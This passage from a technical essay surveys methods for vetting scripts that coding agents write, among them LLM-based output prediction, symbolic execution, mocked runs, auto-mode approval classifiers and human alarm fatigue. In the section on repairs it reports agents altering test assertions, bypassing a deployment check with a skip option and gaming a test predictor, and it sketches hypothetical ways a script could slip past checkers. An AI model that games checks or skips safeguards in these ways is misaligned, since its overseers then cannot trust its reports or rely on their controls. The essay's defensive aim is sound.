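These tests supply the input, but a reviewer often doesn't know what the billing service will return. A reviewer who has the list of disputes can get an exact log for it from a mocked run. Prediction makes more sense when a run takes hours or needs software that nobody has installed. *MLE-World* (2026) applies it to machine learning experiments. Its model predicts the terminal output and the type of error, if any, and derives a confidence score from the probabilities it assigns to each type of outcome.

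The refund script prints nothing, so a correct prediction of its output would be empty. The reviewer has to ask the model to predict the requests the script sends.

### Tracing a run and judging a path

A model can also trace a program line by line in text, writing down each variable as it changes. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, Silva and Perera (2026) have a model write a program, invent an input, trace the program on that input and repair any mistakes it finds, all before the code runs. On 80 programming problems, this produced correct programs 67.5 percent of the time with GPT-5 mini and 69.6 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. A method that runs the code on sample tests scored 64.2 and 74.6 percent, respectively. These figures measure the finished programs, so they don't show how many of the traces were right. The model also chooses its own input, so it may never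 trace a case where the script loses an answer.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on questions that symbolic execution normally answers. They gave each model a complete path through a program, with 103 branches on average, and asked for an input that follows it. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6 percent of the paths. The path descriptions included the result of every branch and a count of every loop pass. Without these details, no model got above 20 percent. A wrong answer does little harm, because running the program on the proposed input shows whether it follows the path.

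Their other task has no such check. The models received 2,010 paths from 120 programs and had to say whether each path ran normally, crashed with a division by zero, or was impossible. The table shows how many paths of each kind two of the models recognised, in percent:

| | All paths | Normal | Crash | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 82.9 | 86.0 | 95.9 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 26.6 | 96.5 |
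| Always answering "crash" | 71.9 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen3-235B classified nearly every impossible path as possible, which would cause false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 classified most of the crashes as impossible, which would cause missed crashes. In one case it found the division by zero but abandoned the correct answer after further reasoning. If a symbolic engine dropped the paths that DeepSeek-R1 classified as impossible, a run could take more than four in five of the dropped paths.

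*Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (Feng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could replace the engine altogether. GPT-4o was trained on KLEE's output for 80 short C programs and tested on 20 others. It predicted the right number of paths for four programs, too few for 11 and too many for five. For one 15-line program, KLEE produced 1,002 paths and the model predicted 12. GPT-4o is now an old model, but path explosion makes the number of paths hard for any model to guess.

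### Judging patches without running the tests

The 93 percent figure often quoted for this kind of prediction comes from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026). The two Meta researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches (sets of edits to a program) meant to fix the same bug and asked whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. The model could search the project's files but couldn't run the project.

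They compared free reasoning with a template in which the model had to state what each patch changes, what each test will do and why, and, if the patches aren't equivalent, which test gives a different result. In one pair, both patches were supposed to print a year as two digits, and one called `format()`. Reasoning freely, the model assumed that this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the project had its own `format()`, which would crash on a number.

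On 200 patches, half of them correct, the template raised accuracy from 87 to 93 percent. On 170 pairs selected to be difficult, accuracy rose from 78.2 to 88.8 percent, with nearly three times as many steps. With the template, the model recognised 93.0 percent of the equivalent pairs but only 82.9 percent of those that differed.

The model could read the tests and compare against a known correct patch, but an agent's one-off script comes with neither. Some of the remaining errors came from guessing what a library function does from its name when the source was unavailable, and a reviewer of the refund script has the same problem with `billing.refund`. No program checks the completed template, so a detailed justification can still be wrong. In a separate test on questions about code, the model carefully traced five functions but missed that later code already handled the problem, and it confidently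 gave a wrong answer.

### Simulating a whole environment

Developers train coding agents by letting them run programs in containers, isolated environments with all the required software installed. Thousands of containers take a lot of storage and maintenance. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers with two language models. One predicts what a command such as `python reproduce.py` would print, and the other predicts whether the agent's final patch would pass the tests. The agent still reads and edits real files, since a model might invent files that don't exist.

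An agent solved 68.4 percent of its tasks with real containers and 60.2 percent with containers simulated by a language model. The model that predicts test results was right 77 percent of the time, and 22 percent of the patches it passed would have failed. Both models also receive the correct patch as a reference, which the agent can't see. No such reference exists for a new script that an agent has just written.

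This accuracy was good enough for training. Agents trained on simulated runs did about as well as those trained on real ones (52.2 against 51.4 percent), perhaps because an agent that receives a slightly wrong message can try something else. An agent that wrongly issues a real refund or deletes real data has no second attempt. In a comparison where the test predictor answered without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the predictor wrongly passed. An agent trained to get its scripts past a model's prediction could learn to do the same.

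*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict exactly what a terminal will show after a command. A similar prompt in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has a section on side effects, but its criteria for a good answer include details like line breaks and spacing. A successful `rm` prints nothing, so a model can predict the output perfectly and still be wrong about which files were deleted.

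### High accuracy and rare harm

Suppose that one script in 1,000 is harmful. A checker that approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time and catches nothing. Now suppose that a model does as well on scripts as Opus 4.5 did on the difficult patches, so that it recognises 82.9 percent of the harmful scripts and 93.0 percent of the harmless ones:

```
10,000 scripts          flagged     approved
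   10 harmful                 8            2
9,990 harmless              699        9,291
```

Only about one warning in 85 is right. Roughly 1 in 5,400 approved scripts is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 scripts before the check. That is an improvement, but the manager can't tell which two approved scripts are harmful.

The model may well do worse than this on scripts that could do harm. Harm often depends on an unusual event, such as a lost reply, and a test of typical runs hardly measures whether the model accounts for such events. If the same model wrote the script, it may overlook the same thing again when reading it. Asking it several times doesn't help much if it misreads the script the same way each time.

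A language model can also err in both directions, raising false alarms and missing real problems, as the results of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 show. An over-approximation can err only by raising false alarms if its assumptions hold, and a mocked run with faithful imitations can err only by missing problems. So a model's approval doesn't prove that a script is safe, and its warning counts as a counterexample only if it comes with an input that someone can test.

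### Documentation, intent and names

A language model can use information that an analyser can't read. The billing provider's documentation may explain how to mark a request as a repeat, and a model that has read it could notice that line 12 doesn't do so. The manager's request was to "let the team know", and a model may guess that the team doesn't need customers' addresses. An analyser would need a written rule to report either problem. This may partly explain why, in the study of Python web applications, a model reading the code found more wrong results than the solver did.

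Names and habits can mislead a model too, as with `format()`. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open-source models the formal rules of a small language and asked whether programs would run or stop with an error. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction. The models did especially badly on the modified rules, and the researchers conclude that the models relied on what they had learned in training. Similarly, a model could read documentation saying that a company's `refund` tool takes cents and still assume dollars.

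OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) argues that an agent looking for security flaws should begin with the code and its purpose. Static application security testing (SAST) tools search code for flaws without running it, often by tracing data from a source to a sink. OpenAI's main objection is that these tools can detect a check but usually can't determine whether it works.

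Its example is a web application that checks an address against a pattern, decodes it and then redirects the user there. Suppose the pattern accepts only addresses on the same site, which begin with a single slash. `/%2Fattacker.net` passes the check, but decoding turns `%2F` into a slash, and a browser treats the result, `//attacker.net`, as another site. The flaw arises because the application checks the address before decoding it. Some flaws, such as the double refund, don't involve data reaching a forbidden place.

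OpenAI gives three reasons for not starting its agent, Codex Security, from a SAST report:

- The agent may spend its effort where the tool has already looked.
- It may inherit the tool's assumptions, for example about which functions make data safe.
- Its developers can't easily tell which flaws the agent found by itself.

The post reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much these problems matter in practice. The last reason concerns people who build such agents more than people who use them. The argument is also about finding unknown flaws in a large project, whereas a reviewer with a 19-line script and a written rule risks less by using a list of effects, particularly if the list covers every possible run. OpenAI still sees uses for the older tools. It gives the agent the Z3 solver for complicated constraints, has it test suspected flaws in a sandbox, and recommends SAST for enforcing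 coding standards and catching known patterns.

### Keeping separate judgements on separate claims

A single answer to "is this script safe?" combines many judgements, and a reader can't tell which of them rest on evidence. Mitchell and Wang's framework splits such a question into claims and rates the evidence for and against each claim separately, as "none", "weak" or "strong".

Their example is a program that reads a payment request with one library, checks its signature with another and then sends the money. The libraries' source code isn't available. The model starts with a general look at the first library's documentation and finds weak support for the claim that the library is safe. It then examines how the parts fit together and finds that no later step would catch a malformed request. So it returns to the library with a narrower question and finds a security notice about that kind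 of request.

The same procedure could work for the refund script. Suppose the claim is that the billing service never pays an invoice twice:

```
after                                        for      against
reading the service's general description    weak     none
seeing that line 12 can repeat a request     weak     weak
finding the page on repeated requests        weak     strong
```

The process always ends if the number of claims is limited, because marks never fall, but the final marks may be wrong. A fixpoint in abstract interpretation covers every run, whereas here the marks have only stopped changing, and a second attempt could settle on different ones. A mistaken "strong" also stays on the record, and later evidence can only add a mark on the other side.

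Mitchell and Wang also suggest recording where evidence comes from, on a scale from the model's own opinion to evidence that a tool or a person has checked. They rate the strength of the evidence separately at each level. Otherwise, a strong opinion and a weak but checked fact could combine into "strong and checked", even though no evidence was both. They haven't yet built or tested the system. If someone built it, a manager could require strong, checked evidence, not just the model's confidence, before trusting the claim about double payments.

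## Combining the checks and acting on their results

No single method gives a reviewer enough evidence to run a script that nobody has read. The reviewer can answer most questions with the fast methods and use the slow ones for the rest.

### An order of work

1. Parse the script and reject anything the analysis can't follow, such as `eval` on a string from an invoice. One such line makes "anything" the only sound effect set, so the later steps would be wasted. The agent can often rewrite the line in seconds.
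2. Compute the effect set and compare it with the permitted effects. This covers every run in one pass and shows which later steps the script needs.
3. Trace sensitive data to the places where the script sends or prints something. The effect set supplies the list of those places.
4. Bound the calls, the time and the spending. The bound also tells the reviewer how far a symbolic search has to go. If the script can handle at most 20 invoices, a search with a limit of 20 passes leaves out no invoice.
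5. Search symbolically around irreversible effects, such as refunds, deletions and outgoing messages. This step is the most likely to run out of time, so it should cover only the rules that the earlier steps couldn't prove.
6. Run the script against mocks. The solver's examples supply invoices and lost answers worth trying, and the run can expose mistakes in the models of library functions that the earlier steps relied on.
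7. Decide whether to run the script, send it back or ask a person.

The order isn't strict. A mocked run on ordinary data takes seconds, and doing it before step 5 avoids a long search of a script that crashes immediately.

Anthropic uses a similar order in auto mode, a setting in which a language model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. A fast filter allows or blocks every other action, and a slower check with written reasoning examines only what the filter blocks.

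### Scripts that only read

If the effect set contains only reads, the reviewer can skip steps 5 and 6 because there is no irreversible effect to search around. The script can then run on the real files in an overlay. Gyawali and colleagues propose discarding the overlay afterwards, which removes any temporary files.

Steps 3 and 4 are usually still necessary. A script can leak a password in the address of a web page it reads, and a query that changes nothing can cost thousands of dollars. The reviewer can stop after step 2 only if the script stays on the local machine, uses no paid service and reads nothing confidential.

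People tend to treat reading as safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give agents, and 98 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases with actual harm or a working attack, 17 percent were leaks of secrets, which restoring a file cannot undo.

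### Which method catches which errors

| Method | Typical false alarm | Typical miss | What can catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect set | An impossible combination of values | An effect missing from a library model | Symbolic search for the alarm, mocked run for the miss |
| Taint analysis | A count that inherits the label of a whole list | A function wrongly labelled as a sanitiser | Two mocked runs that differ only in the secret data |
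| Resource bound | A limit far above any likely run | Retries hidden inside a module | Fetching the data first, or counting requests at the mock |
| Symbolic search | An answer the real service never gives | Anything beyond the search limit | The service's owner for the alarm, interval analysis for the miss |
| Mocked run | An error that only the imitation produces | Data and answers that nobody tried | The service's owner for the alarm, symbolic search for the miss |
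| Language model | A danger inferred from a misleading name | A rare event, such as a lost answer | A mocked run for the alarm, the effect set or symbolic search for the miss |

Some of these errors are common in established tools too. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) traces false alarms in taint analysis to impossible paths, configuration choices and poor models of software frameworks.

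One method can catch another's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. An agent that writes both the stub and the mock can build the same wrong assumption about lost answers into both. Granberry and colleagues apply a similar principle in their pipeline, where no agent judges a result it produced.

### Three results and what to do with them

| Result | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No violation found within the stated assumptions | A proof, or a search that covered every path | Run the script while the assumptions hold |
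| Violation with an example | Inputs and service answers that break a rule | Return the example to the agent for repair |
| Unknown | An alarm without an example, an unfinished search, or code the analysis can't follow | Ask a person |

A script gets the best result only if every rule passes. One violation is enough to send it back, whatever the other rules show.

If the system used only one method, "unknown" would be the most common result. By the definitions above, 57 percent of the functions that Granberry and colleagues checked with CrossHair would be unknown, because the search stopped early or never completed a path. Nobody could carefully answer a question about every unknown result, so the system should first try a different method, then ask the agent for a simpler script. Any remaining question should be one the person can answer, such as "Does the billing service pay again if it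 receives the same request twice?"

The response can also depend on whether the script's effects are reversible. If the checks return an unknown result about local files, the script can run with its changes held in an overlay until a person has looked at them. The run itself has to wait if the unknown result is about refunds.

### Repairs that satisfy only the checker

An agent can often repair a script if it learns what went wrong. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent which files each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and the file system held them until the user could reject them.

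But the easiest way for the agent to eliminate a counterexample may not be what the manager wants. Given the double-refund example, the agent could change line 2 to `LIMIT = 0`. If every amount is above zero, the script then refunds nobody, so it satisfies the spending cap and the rules about addresses and double refunds. Or the agent could move the retry into a second script that runs a minute later. Each script then sends one request per invoice and passes the checks, but the customer may still receive two payments.

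Real agents have done similar things. Zhong and colleagues cite reports in which an agent changed a test's assertions to make the test pass, without fixing the faulty code. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. These cases show that the problem occurs but not how often.

False alarms create a different danger, because the agent may damage a correct script to silence one. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a case where an analyser's documented fix is to remove an unused field from a Java class, although removing it would break the program. The system should therefore reproduce each counterexample in a mocked run before asking for a repair.

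The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose that a checker misses one harmful draft in ten, and that an agent keeps submitting harmful drafts whose chances of passing are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^n after n attempts:

```
 1 attempt      10%
 3 attempts     27%
10 attempts     65%
20 attempts     88%
```

Most agents would fix the problem long before the twentieth attempt, so this is a pessimistic case. Auto mode prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Granberry and colleagues allow two attempts to repair a faulty stub or contract.

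The agent shouldn't be able to edit the rules, the stubs or the mocks. The rules should include something the script must do, such as requesting a refund for every dispute of at most 50 dollars, so that a script with `LIMIT = 0` fails. A repaired script should go through all seven steps again, since a repair can introduce a new effect.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 scripts are harmful, but that the check is better than the language model in the earlier calculation. It catches 9 of them and flags 2 percent of the others:

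```
real alarms       9
false alarms      2% of 9,990, about 200
all alarms        209
share real        9 / 209, about 4%
```

On Bhardwaj's benchmark, where half of the 540 skills are malicious, the same check would flag 243 malicious skills and about 5 harmless ones, so 98 percent of its alarms would be real. Malicious skills are much rarer outside benchmarks. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 published skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 16 in 10,000.

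Catching the tenth harmful script would barely change the share of real alarms, which would rise from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. Halving the false alarms would raise it to about 8 percent. A second check that looks only at flagged scripts can remove many more. Anthropic measured both stages of auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real actions that had gone too far. If the same error rates applied to the 10,000 scripts, the results would be:

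| | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Alarms for 10,000 scripts | 858 | 48 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses more harmful actions. The 17 percent miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only about nine missed actions. When an effect is irreversible, a reviewer may prefer the longer list from before that stage.

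### How people respond to alarms

Someone has to examine the 209 alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms from the static analyser that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses on its advertising software. Of these, 328 were false, and each false alarm took a developer 10 to 20 minutes to inspect. At that rate, 209 alarms would take 35 to 70 hours, though alarms about short scripts are probably quicker to check. The best filters in the study combined a language model with static analysis, and they removed 94 to 98 percent of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones.

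False alarms also make developers trust the checks less. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers, more than two-thirds of which named false alarms as a recurring problem. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), developers in an earlier Microsoft survey were willing to accept some missed bugs in return for far fewer false alarms. That preference is sensible for ordinary bugs, which developers can fix later, but harder to defend for a script that runs once and moves money.

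*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on fatigue. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so the gap between human reviewers and auto mode may be smaller in everyday work. If reviewers did no better with the 209 alarms, they would stop about one of the nine harmful scripts.

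Knowing the risks of coding agents doesn't seem to make developers review the agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved actions without a close look.

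Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they suggest people read plans. A whole script with its list of effects is closer to a plan than to a single request.

### When a result expires

A result applies to one script under stated conditions, and a change in those conditions can overturn it:

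| What changed | Example | How to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Someone makes `LIMIT` an input and sets it to 5,000 | Compare each argument with the range the analysis assumed |
| Files or data | New disputes arrive after the mocked run | Store a version number or hash for everything the script read |
| Permissions | An administrator gives the token access to production | Record the token's rights and read them again before the run |
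| Packages | A new version of the billing module retries requests by itself | Fix exact versions in a lockfile, a list of every package in use |
| The analyser | A new release reports a problem that the old one missed | Record the analyser's version with the result |

The last row comes from a pattern that Wadhams and colleagues call "new version new answer". It can also help the reviewer, when an update fixes a bug that had made the tool approve a faulty script.

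Some results stay valid longer than others. The proof that no request exceeds 50 dollars holds for any list of disputes, so new disputes don't affect it. A mocked run gives little evidence about invoices it didn't include, so its result can be out of date within minutes.

People's approvals should expire too. Zhong and colleagues point out that a program's effects can change with its arguments or environment, so approval of a command's text doesn't carry over to its next use. Yet Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

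The code that runs must be exactly the code that passed the checks, and the interpreter must read it the same way the checker did.

### What the reviewer should see

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial agents show the raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to files, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. A concrete list of effects could help in the same way. The report on a script should contain:

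- the user's request in its original words, beside a one-sentence description of what the script does;
- the effects, with irreversible ones at the top and amounts in familiar units, such as "30 refunds, at most 900 dollars in total";
- each violation as a short sequence of events that the reviewer can follow;
- each unknown as a question, with the name of someone who might know the answer;
- the assumptions about outside services, and the source of each one;
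- the limits of any search that didn't finish;
- the changes since the last version, including effects that have disappeared;
- the conditions under which the result expires.

The reviewer also needs more options than yes and no. Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. For example, a manager who rejects the refund script because of the e-mail addresses wants the same script with a different message, but an agent that receives only "no" might abandon the refunds.
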